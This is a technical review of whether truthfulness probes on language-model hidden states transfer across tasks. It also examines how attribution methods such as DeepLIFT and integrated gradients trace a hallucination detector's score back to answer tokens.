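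Difficulty can limit transfer even within one subject. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on similar statements with only two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. The model already had the geographical knowledge, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap. With two cities, the model can check each one separately without counting. A probe that detects this kind of check may have nothing to detect when counting is necessary. The five-city statements are also longer, which may have contributed to the gap.

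Probes were similarly limited in arithmetic. Those trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports some of the worst transfer results for hallucination detectors. Its logistic regression on the hidden states of Llama-2 7B scored 0.795 on RAGTruth but 0.514 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Azaria and Mitchell's method fell from 0.749 to 0.552. Part of the drop may have occurred because RAGTruth's task-type shortcut was not available on SQuAD.

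The same paper also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. Logistic regression scored 0.45 to 0.56 in these tests, but it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even when trained and tested on the same task. The probes had barely learned anything that could transfer, so their failure on other tasks is little evidence against a general feature.

### Answers that the model wrote itself

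Much of the evidence for a general feature comes from sentences that researchers wrote or built from templates. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested probes on sentences more like a model's real mistakes. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got an average accuracy of 0.828 at layer 16 of Llama-2 7B, close to the original 0.830.

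Servedio and colleagues then made the false statements more plausible. They chose false entries that the model gave a fairly high probability, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's swapped entries could produce sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." They also dropped facts whose correct entries had too low a probability under the model. On the new statements, probes trained on the original ones had an accuracy of 0.745, and probes trained on the new ones reached 0.769. Likelihood alone can't explain this success, because the false statements in the new dataset were often more likely than the true ones.

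Accuracy fell much further when the model wrote the statements. The researchers asked it each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only those it answered correctly about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. They trained the probe on answers to questions from all but one of the source trivia websites and tested it on the remaining one. Its average accuracy for Llama-2 7B was 0.594 at the best layer, and tuning the cut-off didn't help.

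The training data was also model-generated, so the result isn't simply a failure to transfer from templates to real answers. The choice of questions probably matters more. Each question contributed about as many correct answers as incorrect ones, so the probe couldn't do well by recognising easy questions or familiar names. The result may show how little the probe can detect without those cues.

Another possible explanation is that the model had no reliable truth feature for these questions. A model that gets the same question right half the time may not have settled on an answer, so its hidden states might not distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Errors by GPT-4o mini would also lower the accuracy. These explanations don't apply in the same way to questions that the model consistently gets right or wrong, and a hallucination detector will encounter many of those.

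### LAFaCT on unfamiliar question sets

The table gives the AUROC of LAFaCT and SAR for each of the five question sets in Wang and colleagues' leave-one-out test. SAR, which needs no labels, scores uncertainty from the model's output probabilities and gives more weight to tokens relevant to the question.

| Question set | LAFaCT, same set in training | LAFaCT, set left out | SAR, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
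| CoQA (conversation) | 0.891 | 0.749 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA | 0.858 | 0.712 | 0.806 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.882 | 0.753 | 0.621 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.871 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| MedQuad (medicine) | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.723 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.737 | 0.695 |

The SAR average is doubtful. SAR needs no training, so its score for medicine should be the same in every experiment, but the paper's main results give 0.633 instead of 0.723. With the lower figure, the average would be 0.677.

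LAFaCT's average of 0.737 is well above chance, so something it learned on the other four sets carries over. MIND fell from 0.832 to 0.667. Although it was trained on thousands of labelled answers from other tasks, it scored below either figure for SAR, an uncertainty score that uses no labels. LAFaCT also scored more than nine points below SAR on TriviaQA.

The largest drop was on arithmetic, which is consistent with Azizian and colleagues' finding that mathematics is isolated from other tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that LAFaCT transfers better than the other methods because of the angular penalty used to train its second network. If so, its advantage is little evidence of how well the proxy classifier transfers, since that classifier uses a different penalty. The supervised version of HaloScope, which is more like the proxy classifier, did slightly worse than MIND on unfamiliar datasets.

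### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A probe with two labels must place every statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third class. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge from training supports it enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and "neither" otherwise.

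Outside researchers rarely know what a model has learned, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented things it couldn't have learned about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They built three datasets, on cities, medicines and word meanings, each with true, false and "neither" statements, and tested 16 models.

Adding conformal prediction gave three existing kinds of two-label probe a way to abstain. This method uses labelled examples to decide which labels are plausible for a new statement. A statement counted as "neither" if both labels were plausible or if none was. The probes still often labelled statements about invented places as true or false with confidence, and they transferred poorly between datasets.

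The researchers' own method combines the scores of separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither", and examines every token instead of only the last. It transferred better than the other probes, and the researchers conclude that models encode a third signal distinct from true and false. But invented names may be easy to recognise by their odd spelling, so this signal could reflect unfamiliar strings of letters more than missing knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that invented names need further validation as a stand-in for facts a model hasn't learned. Real places that were missing from a model's training data would make a better test.

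The paper also reports that the "true" and "false" directions aren't opposites, and infers that truth and falsehood don't lie on a single axis. But this can happen even when they do. Suppose a hidden state has one number for truth and one for unfamiliarity. True statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" statements (0, 3), with equally many of each. A simple "true" classifier points from the average of the other two classes to the average of the true one:

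(1, 0) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −1.5)

By the same calculation, the "false" classifier points along (−1.5, −1.5). The two classifiers' directions are at right angles, even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites in the first number, because both classifiers have learned to give lower scores to unfamiliar names. The paper's result therefore leaves open whether a single truth axis exists for statements the model knows something about.

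For a factuality probe, a score near 0.5 can mean either that the model has no relevant knowledge or that the probe cannot read the knowledge the model has.

### Can both sides be right?

Ying and colleagues argue that general directions coexist with task-specific ones and with others that work for only some tasks. Their main evidence is that probes trained on the five basic types of statement scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets, but a single probe trained on all of the datasets together did well on every one. In one of the two further datasets, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt asks for false statements, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as a lie.

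They conclude that a general direction existed and that narrower training had missed it. But joint training can also succeed by adding task-specific features together. Suppose true and false answers to task A differ by 3 in one number and not at all in another, and the reverse holds for task B. Each number has a variance of 1. A probe trained on task A scores Φ(3/√2), or 0.98, on A and 0.5 on B. A probe that adds the two numbers scores Φ(3/2), or 0.93, on both. This second probe looks general, but it would score 0.5 on a third task with its own feature.

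Azizian and colleagues found much the same in practice. Their jointly trained probe did about as well as the sum of the separate probes, and slightly worse than each separate probe on its own task. They took this as evidence that the directions are separate, while Ying and colleagues took successful joint training as evidence for a general direction. The two groups partly mean different things by "general". Ying and colleagues call a direction general if it separates the labels in every domain, and they accept that it may combine narrower ones.

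In the dataset where true statements count as lies, a probe that followed literal truth should score close to 0. The joint probe scores well both there and on ordinary facts, so it can't be following literal truth in both. It may be following something closer to honesty, or to what the user expects. The sycophancy labels also depend on whether the model changed its answer, which isn't the same as whether the new answer is wrong.

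Transfer among the five basic types is therefore better evidence of a shared feature than the joint probe. The researchers also showed that task-specific directions exist. They removed the directions that worked on every domain, then those that worked for groups of domains, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were accurate on their own domain but close to guessing on the others. In another experiment, they erased the information that predicts one type of truth. Probes for the remaining types still scored perfectly on their own data but often failed on some of the other types. A probe can evidently succeed on its own task without using everything the tasks have in common.

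More varied training data may lead probes to rely more on the shared part. Ying and colleagues cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. The six training tasks that Azizian and colleagues used may have been too few.

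The two camps also disagree about how to compare directions. Hidden states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, and weights on the latter barely affect a probe's scores. Ordinary cosine similarity counts them all equally. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, which records how the test data varies:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

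Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the data has a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, the probes rank nearly every answer the same way, and their variance-weighted cosine is 0.995.

The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence of separate features. But the weighted measure doesn't explain why transfer succeeds, because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and is almost always right there, so the measure mostly reflects how closely the other agrees with an accurate probe.

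### What a transfer test cannot settle

A probe can fail on a new task even if the hidden states contain a general truth feature, because the probe may have relied on a stronger confounder, as in the earlier two-feature example. This may be why the detectors dropped to near 0.5 on SQuAD.

Successful transfer is just as ambiguous, because confounders can transfer too. Suppose the hidden states contain no truth feature, only a confounder whose average differs between true and false answers by 2 in the first task and 1.5 in the second. A probe would score 0.92 on the first task and Φ(1.5/√2), or 0.86, on the second, which most papers would report as strong generalisation. Uncertainty could easily transfer like this and still fail on the association-driven errors that Cheang and colleagues studied.

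A better test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers would train a probe on several tasks with different confounders, so that it couldn't rely on a single confounder for all of them, and then test it on a new task where the remaining possible confounders are absent or reversed. The retrained probe of von Klinski and colleagues comes close, but its training and test data contained only questions the model could answer. LAFaCT's leave-one-out test covers questions the model gets wrong but leaves the confounders in place.

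## How attribution traces a probe's score back to words

A factuality probe gives one score to a whole answer, but LAFaCT requires knowing which words that score depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore trace the score backwards through half of the language model and divide it among the answer's tokens. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different results for which tokens matter.

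### From the words to the score and back

Llama-2 7B first converts each token into an embedding, the list of 4,096 numbers that enters its first layer. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so a city's name enters the model identically in a true answer and in a false one. Information about which answer is true can appear only once the layers have combined the token with the others.

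The proxy classifier uses only the last token's hidden state at layer 16. An earlier token can affect the score only through attention, the part of each layer that copies information from one token to another. That information can reach the last token directly or through tokens in between.

Attribution follows this path in reverse. It starts from the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one number changed very slightly. For a logistic-regression probe, the gradient for the j-th number in the hidden state is

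∂p/∂h_j = p(1 − p) × w_j

The calculation then moves backward one layer at a time. At each layer, it multiplies the gradient for the layer's output by the effect of the layer's input on that output, and adds up the results over all routes. One backward pass produces a gradient for every number in every embedding. LAFaCT's two-layer proxy adds only one step, at the start.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A confident probe therefore has tiny gradients, even though the words of the answer made it confident. This problem, called saturation, is one reason researchers have looked for alternatives to the plain gradient.

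### Three ways to divide a score

Let f be the function that computes the score from the embeddings. Let x_i be one number in the embeddings and x′_i the matching number in the attribution baseline, the input used for comparison.

The simplest method is gradient × input:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

Gradient-times-input attribution multiplies the input's distance from a baseline by the gradient at the real input. This gives the right contribution only if the gradient stays the same from the baseline to the input. Many versions set the baseline to zero, so the distance is the input itself.

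Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) dropped that assumption in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). In practice, researchers average the gradient at a number of points on the line, and each point needs its own run through the model.

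DeepLIFT, which LAFaCT uses, needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced this version of it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline, then replaces the gradient of each step with a multiplier. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function g with a single input z, it is

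m = (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

For each function, DeepLIFT divides the total change in output by the total change in input. It multiplies these ratios along each route back to x_i, adds up the routes, and multiplies the result by x_i − x′_i. A variant keeps positive and negative contributions separate at nonlinear steps.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are both designed to satisfy the same rule:

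Σ A_i = f(x) − f(x′)

The contributions add up to the difference between the score for the input and the score for the baseline. Gradient × input doesn't guarantee this. Suppose f = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), the input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The score rises from 0 to 4, and the methods divide it as follows:

| Method | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2 | 5 |
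| Integrated gradients | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |

Gradient × input makes the contributions too large because f stays at zero for the first fifth of the line from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole line, including that flat part, which reduces both contributions by a fifth. DeepLIFT reduces them by the same amount because its multiplier is the rise in the output (4) divided by the rise in the sum inside the function (5, from −1 to 4).

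The error can be much larger in a language model. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the sum of the contributions was from the model's score for the next token. On 200 factual prompts, gradient × input had a normalised error of 1.01, meaning the error was about as large as the score itself.

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients sometimes give different results. Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, while DeepLIFT also depends on how the network computes it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that two networks with identical outputs can therefore get different DeepLIFT contributions.

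Wang and colleagues chose DeepLIFT because it handles saturation and avoids the errors that come from averaging over a limited number of points. It is also fast. On Llama-2 7B, all of LAFaCT added 0.14 seconds to the 2.49 seconds the model took to write an answer.

### The padding baseline

An attribution explains the difference between an answer's score and a baseline's score, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the answer. Suppose a proxy classifier gives an answer a 0.2 probability of being true. If it gives the baseline 0.7, the contributions add up to −0.5 and explain why the answer looks less true than the baseline. If it gives the baseline 0.1, they add up to +0.1 and explain why the same answer looks more true.

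LAFaCT's baseline is a row of padding tokens, the filler that developers add to short texts to match the length of longer ones. Padding makes no factual claim, so it is a reasonable candidate for a neutral input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes DeepLIFT's reference as a typical, uninformative value for each feature.

But the proxy classifier learned from hidden states at the end of real answers, and its training doesn't determine what score it should give a row of padding. It might score the padding as true, false or anything in between, and the contributions would still add up correctly.

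The choice of baseline can also change which token ranks first. If the score is 2x₁ + x₂ and both inputs are 1, a baseline of (0, 0) gives contributions of 2 and 1. A baseline of (1, 0) gives 0 and 1, because the first input equals its baseline value.

Other researchers have chosen different baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of zeros for text. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, used the embedding of a blank space. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also list the average input and samples from the training data as options. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that papers should report them. Wang and colleagues report their baseline but don't test whether LAFaCT would select the same tokens with another one.

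### Why attention complicates DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT's two rules cover weighted sums and nonlinear functions of a single input, but attention also uses other operations. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The model multiplies one token's query by another's key to get an attention score, uses a softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplies the values by those weights. DeepLIFT's rules don't cover these multiplications, because both factors depend on the input, or the softmax, because every weight depends on every score.

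*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that DeepLIFT's public implementation kept the ordinary gradient for some operations that its rules didn't cover. For multiplication, the gradient can overstate an input's contribution, as an example from Edin and colleagues shows. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 (4 × 3) and a key of 15 (5 × 3), whose product is 180. An input of zero would give a product of zero, so the input's contribution is 180. The gradient is the sum of the effect of changing the query with the key held fixed and the effect of changing the key with the query held fixed. Multiplying this sum by the input gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, twice the true figure.

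Integrated gradients gets this case right. The product is 20 times the square of the input, so its gradient rises steadily from 0 to 120 as the input goes from 0 to 3. The average gradient is 60, and 3 × 60 = 180.

The softmax can make an important token look unimportant. Edin and colleagues describe three tokens with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, for an output of 1. If the first token's score falls sharply, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output also stays at 1 if only the second token's score falls, and it drops to zero only if both scores fall.

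The gradient changes one score at a time, so it misses this joint effect. If g_j measures how much the output depends on the j-th weight s_j, the gradient for that token's attention score is

s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Every term is zero when the tokens with substantial weight affect the output equally. Edin and colleagues found cases close to this in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. An answer that repeats a name could have this problem, since attention may collect the same information from both mentions. The mentions would still get some credit through their values, which the model adds up directly, but attribution would undercount their role in determining where attention goes.

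Applying DeepLIFT to a language model therefore requires choices that its original rules don't cover. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, had to rewrite the backward pass to use it on BERT, an earlier language model, and they changed the algorithm to save memory. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handled attention. If their software uses ordinary gradients for attention, the contributions may not add up to f(x) − f(x′), and the theoretical case for DeepLIFT over gradient × input is weaker.

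### From contributions to selected tokens

LAFaCT reduces each token's 4,096 contributions to a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), turns the norms into Factual Criticality shares with a softmax, and keeps the top tokens until they cover 80% of the total. The size of the norms affects how many tokens it keeps, as two answers of four tokens each show:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Tokens kept |
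|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A: norm | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | |
| Answer A: share | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 1 and 3 |
| Answer B: norm | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Answer B: share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | All four |

In answer A, tokens 1 and 3 together have about 93% of the total. In answer B, the three largest shares add up to only 75%, so LAFaCT needs the fourth token as well.

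Token 3 of answer B has three times the norm of token 2, yet their shares are almost equal because a softmax depends on the differences between norms, not their ratios. Multiplying all of answer B's norms by 100 would leave the ratios unchanged, but LAFaCT would keep only two tokens. Dividing each norm by the total instead of applying a softmax would avoid this dependence on scale and keep three tokens in both cases.

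LAFaCT can use the norm to select tokens for analysis but not to mark which ones are errors, because the norm drops the sign of each contribution.

Because LAFaCT squares a token's contributions before adding them, it can rank a token with no net effect on the score above one that raises it. Suppose one token has contributions of +3 and −3, and another has +1 and +1. The first has no net effect on the score, while the second raises it by 2. But their norms are about 4.2 and 1.4, so LAFaCT ranks the first token higher. The size and sign of contributions are meaningful because the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a rule that no longer holds for the norms.

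LAFaCT always selects some tokens. If the proxy's score hardly depends on any token, the shares become nearly equal and LAFaCT keeps about 80% of the answer. Equal shares are not a reliable sign that the proxy has found no signal, because a good proxy could produce small norms on a particular answer, and a proxy that had memorised random labels could produce large ones.

### Does selecting tokens help?

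Wang and colleagues tested the selection step by replacing DeepLIFT with other methods while keeping the rest of LAFaCT. The table gives the AUROC on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, the arithmetic set:

| Tokens passed to the second network | TruthfulQA, Llama 2 | TruthfulQA, Llama 3 | GSM8K, Llama 2 | GSM8K, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.820 | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.843 |
| Last token only | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.821 | 0.836 |
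| Chosen by token probability | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.843 |
| Chosen by semantic importance | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Chosen by gradient × input | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.871 |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.891 |
| Chosen by DeepLIFT | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.871 | 0.893 |

These results are good evidence that selection helps. Selecting tokens with DeepLIFT beats using all of them by 3.6 to 8.4 points. It also beats selecting them by semantic importance (how much they matter to the text's meaning) by about 3 points in every test. Something in the proxy's score evidently guides selection better than meaning alone does.

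The evidence that DeepLIFT is the best attribution method is weaker. DeepLIFT comes first in three of the four tests, but its lead over the next best method is never more than a point. On one TruthfulQA test set of roughly 204 answers, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.02 if half the answers are true. Averaging over three random splits and testing every method on the same answers reduce the uncertainty, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much remains.

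Another study used GPT-4 to mark the key tokens in TruthfulQA answers, defined as the fewest words that express the main factual claim or contain an error. These tokens had significantly higher Factual Criticality scores than the rest. This supports the modest claim that attribution favours words with factual content over words like "the" and "of". It is weaker evidence that attribution finds errors, because key tokens also include the main claims of correct answers.

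The plot of the scores also suggests that LAFaCT selects a fairly broad set of tokens. Its scale ends at 17.5%, so if it includes every token, no token had more than 17.5% of its answer's total score. LAFaCT would then always have needed at least five tokens to reach 80%.

LAFaCT can identify the relevant tokens and still misclassify an answer. In one example, a model had to work out the cost of three $1 cans of soda, two soups that each cost as much as the three sodas together, and a sandwich that cost three times as much as one soup. The sandwich should cost $9, but the model tripled the price of both soups and got $18. LAFaCT gave high scores to the tokens in the calculation but still classified the answer as true. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correct steps outweighed the single wrong one.

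Wang and colleagues tried four proxy classifiers: logistic regression and a two-layer network on the last token, and a two-layer network and a recurrent network on all tokens. Each classifier on its own did substantially worse than the full LAFaCT system, which did about equally well with any of the four.

This result supports the practical claim that LAFaCT doesn't need a carefully tuned proxy, but it has two possible explanations. Attribution might select the same tokens with all four proxies, as one would expect if the signal were in specific places. Or the selected tokens might differ, and the second network might do well on any reasonable selection. The poor results from using all tokens show that the selection matters to some extent. Comparing the tokens selected with each proxy would help decide between the explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much they overlap.

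### How faithful is DeepLIFT?

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the output depends on. Researchers usually test this by removing tokens and measuring how much the output changes. The change should be large when they remove the top-ranked tokens (comprehensiveness) and small when they keep only those tokens (sufficiency, where a lower score is better).

Edin and colleagues compared attribution methods on seven language models and six datasets, two of which involve checking factual claims. The table gives the averages over the six datasets for Llama 3.1 8B:

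| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.50 |

DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients on comprehensiveness but has the worst sufficiency of the five methods. AttnLRP and GIM, which both modify the backward pass to suit language models, do far better on both measures. GIM, for example, halves the gradient at multiplications to prevent double counting. The researchers developed GIM themselves and tuned one of its settings on two of the six datasets, using a different model. This could have favored GIM, but it can't explain the success of AttnLRP, which other researchers developed.

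DeepLIFT did slightly better against the older methods in *Noiser* (2025). On LongRA, one of the paper's tasks, DeepLIFT averaged 2.58 for faithfulness across six models, compared with 2.40 for gradient × input and 2.25 for integrated gradients. Occlusion, which removes tokens and measures the effect, scored 3.01, and the paper's own method scored 5.07. Eight of the ten methods have identical scores on two different Gemma models, which looks like a copying error, so the averages need some caution. Leaving out one of those models doesn't change DeepLIFT's rank.

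Even established attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn that gradient-based methods can poorly approximate the effects of changing a model directly. Their alternative learns a ranking by training on those effects. It scored 5.6 on a benchmark for finding important components inside a model, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry.

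Most of these tests concern a language model's own predictions, whereas LAFaCT attributes the score of a probe. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) comes closer to LAFaCT's case, comparing attributions for linear and multilayer classifiers with the effects of steering 116 features inside a language model. For the linear classifier, the attributions had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but only −0.05 with their direction. For the multilayer classifier, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.28 with size and no significant correlation with direction. The study didn't include DeepLIFT, but on a purely linear function DeepLIFT gives the same contributions as integrated gradients. LAFaCT may therefore lose little by dropping the sign of its attributions, which seems to be less reliable than their size.

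An attribution method can also help LAFaCT without being very faithful. Jantsch and colleagues tested gradient × input on factual sentences that Llama 3.1 8B had to complete. They scored each method by taking the model's average performance with only the top-ranked tokens and subtracting its average performance without them. Gradient × input scored 8.69, barely above the 8.56 for a random ranking, while integrated gradients scored 14.57 and their own method 28.09. Yet in LAFaCT, tokens chosen by gradient × input gave an AUROC within about two points of DeepLIFT's in all four tests. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and attributed different scores, and LAFaCT ranks tokens by their norms. Still, it suggests that a good AUROC after selection is little evidence that the attribution found the words the proxy's score depends on.

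## What attribution can and cannot reveal about the signal

Even a perfectly faithful attribution method would show only which parts of an answer a probe's score depends on, not whether the score depends on them because they track truth. The method uses the probe, the answer and a baseline, with no comparison between the answer and the facts. Its attributions would be equally faithful for a probe trained on wrong labels.

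Attribution locates a signal without identifying what it represents. Sometimes the location makes this obvious, but often a truth signal and a confounder would be in the same place.

### Named features and tokens

The earlier probe gives its truth feature a weight of 1 and its confounder a weight of 2, and the average gaps between true and false answers on these features are also 1 and 2. If the average false answer is the baseline and the average true answer is the input, the truth feature contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the probe's total before the logistic function, and the confounder contributes 2 × 2 = 4. An analyst who knew that the confounder measured likelihood would see that likelihood accounted for four-fifths of the difference.

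LAFaCT gives one score per token instead of a list of named features. Suppose both features in the example depend entirely on one name in the answer. The name would contribute 5 if the probe used both features, 1 if it used only the truth feature, and 4 if it used only the confounder. All three probes would rank the name first and give every other token a score of 0.

In one of LAFaCT's published examples, a model was asked to name a Boston baseball team known for raising awareness of the disease ALS, and it answered the Boston Red Sox instead of Boston College. Wang and colleagues say that Factual Criticality accurately pinpoints the error because "Red Sox" gets a high score. A probe that tracks truth could produce this attribution map, but so could one that measures how familiar the team is or how strongly the model associates it with Boston, since these properties depend on the same words.

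### When the location exposes a confounder

Attribution is most useful when a confounder is located where the intended signal can't be. The classic success is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). Hans was a horse who seemed able to count but was reading his questioners' faces.

The case involved the winning entry in PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition competition. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's pictures came from the photo site Flickr, and those of horses very often carried a copyright mark. Attribution maps showed the classifier focusing on the mark. One test image could be enough to reveal this, because anyone can see that a copyright mark isn't part of a horse.

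The bracket test by von Klinski and colleagues allows a similar check in text, since most of the probes they tested on Llama preferred a wrong sum in the right brackets. A faithful attribution would assign much of the score to the brackets, and an analyst would know that a bracket's shape can't make a sum correct. Large contributions from a system prompt that only sets the tone of the answer would be just as suspicious. Punctuation can matter, though, since moving a decimal point can make a true answer false.

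The analyst also has to recognise what the attribution map shows. A copyright mark is easy to recognise as an irrelevant cue, but if a probe slightly favoured familiar surnames, the map would appear to show it using names sensibly.

### Length has no location

Attribution can miss confounders that are properties of the whole answer, such as its length. Suppose a probe uses only the number of tokens. DeepLIFT subtracts the baseline from the input element by element, so the two must have the same shape. LAFaCT therefore has to compare a 50-token answer with 50 padding tokens. If the probe counts padding like any other token, it gives both the same score, so every contribution is zero.

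LAFaCT would still keep about 80% of the answer's tokens, as it does whenever their scores are equal. A real probe would probably estimate length less directly, perhaps from connecting words that are common in long answers. Attribution would give those words some credit, but few readers would guess from a highlighted "therefore" that the probe was measuring length.

### Suppressor variables

A probe can also rely on a feature that carries no information about truth by itself. Suppose one number in the hidden state rises when an answer is true but also when its style is formal, and another number depends only on formality. Let y be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let d be the formality of the answer, which is unrelated to truth:

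h₁ = y + d
h₂ = d

Neither number gives the label y exactly, and h₂ alone is useless for predicting it. But h₁ − h₂ = y, so a probe with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. Here h₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses an example of this kind, following earlier work by Haufe and colleagues.

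For a true answer with a formality of 3, the two numbers are 4 and 3. With a baseline of zero, they contribute 4 and −3, for a total of 1. The second number looks useless, but its contribution is three-quarters the size of the first's. LAFaCT drops minus signs, so words that affect only formality could rank close to words that affect truth.

Other attribution methods share this problem with DeepLIFT. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof by Kindermans and colleagues that, on a linear model, several gradient-based and related methods just return the weights, and a suppressor has a weight like any other feature.

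Whether it is an error to call h₂ important depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with what is being predicted. By that standard, the attribution is wrong. But it correctly describes the probe, because changing h₂ would change the score. It would be a mistake to infer from this that the words behind h₂ carry information about truth.

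LAFaCT defines factuality signals as discriminative features that the classifier relies on. This definition conflates being discriminative with being used by the classifier. A classifier can rely on a suppressor, which isn't discriminative on its own.

Haufe and colleagues (2014) proposed a correction for linear classifiers, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses to identify the brain areas behind a decoder's decisions. For a probe with one output, it converts the weights w into a pattern

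a = Σw / Var(w·h)

where Σ records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. In the formality example, with equally many true and false answers, the pattern is (1, 0), so the suppressor disappears. In the earlier example with a truth feature and a confounder, the pattern is in the proportion (1, 2), and the confounder still looks twice as important as truth. The correction identifies features that vary with the probe's output, and a confounder does that by definition.

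### Attribution on randomised models

Even the claim that a map reflects what a classifier has learned needs testing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for the attribution maps used with image classifiers. One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. The other trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels. If a map stays the same in either test, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

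The tests covered a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient changed as it should. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the contributions. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When signs were ignored, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized. Both methods multiply the input by something like a gradient, so a strong input can stand out whatever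 the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues put DeepLIFT in the same family but didn't report separate test results for it.

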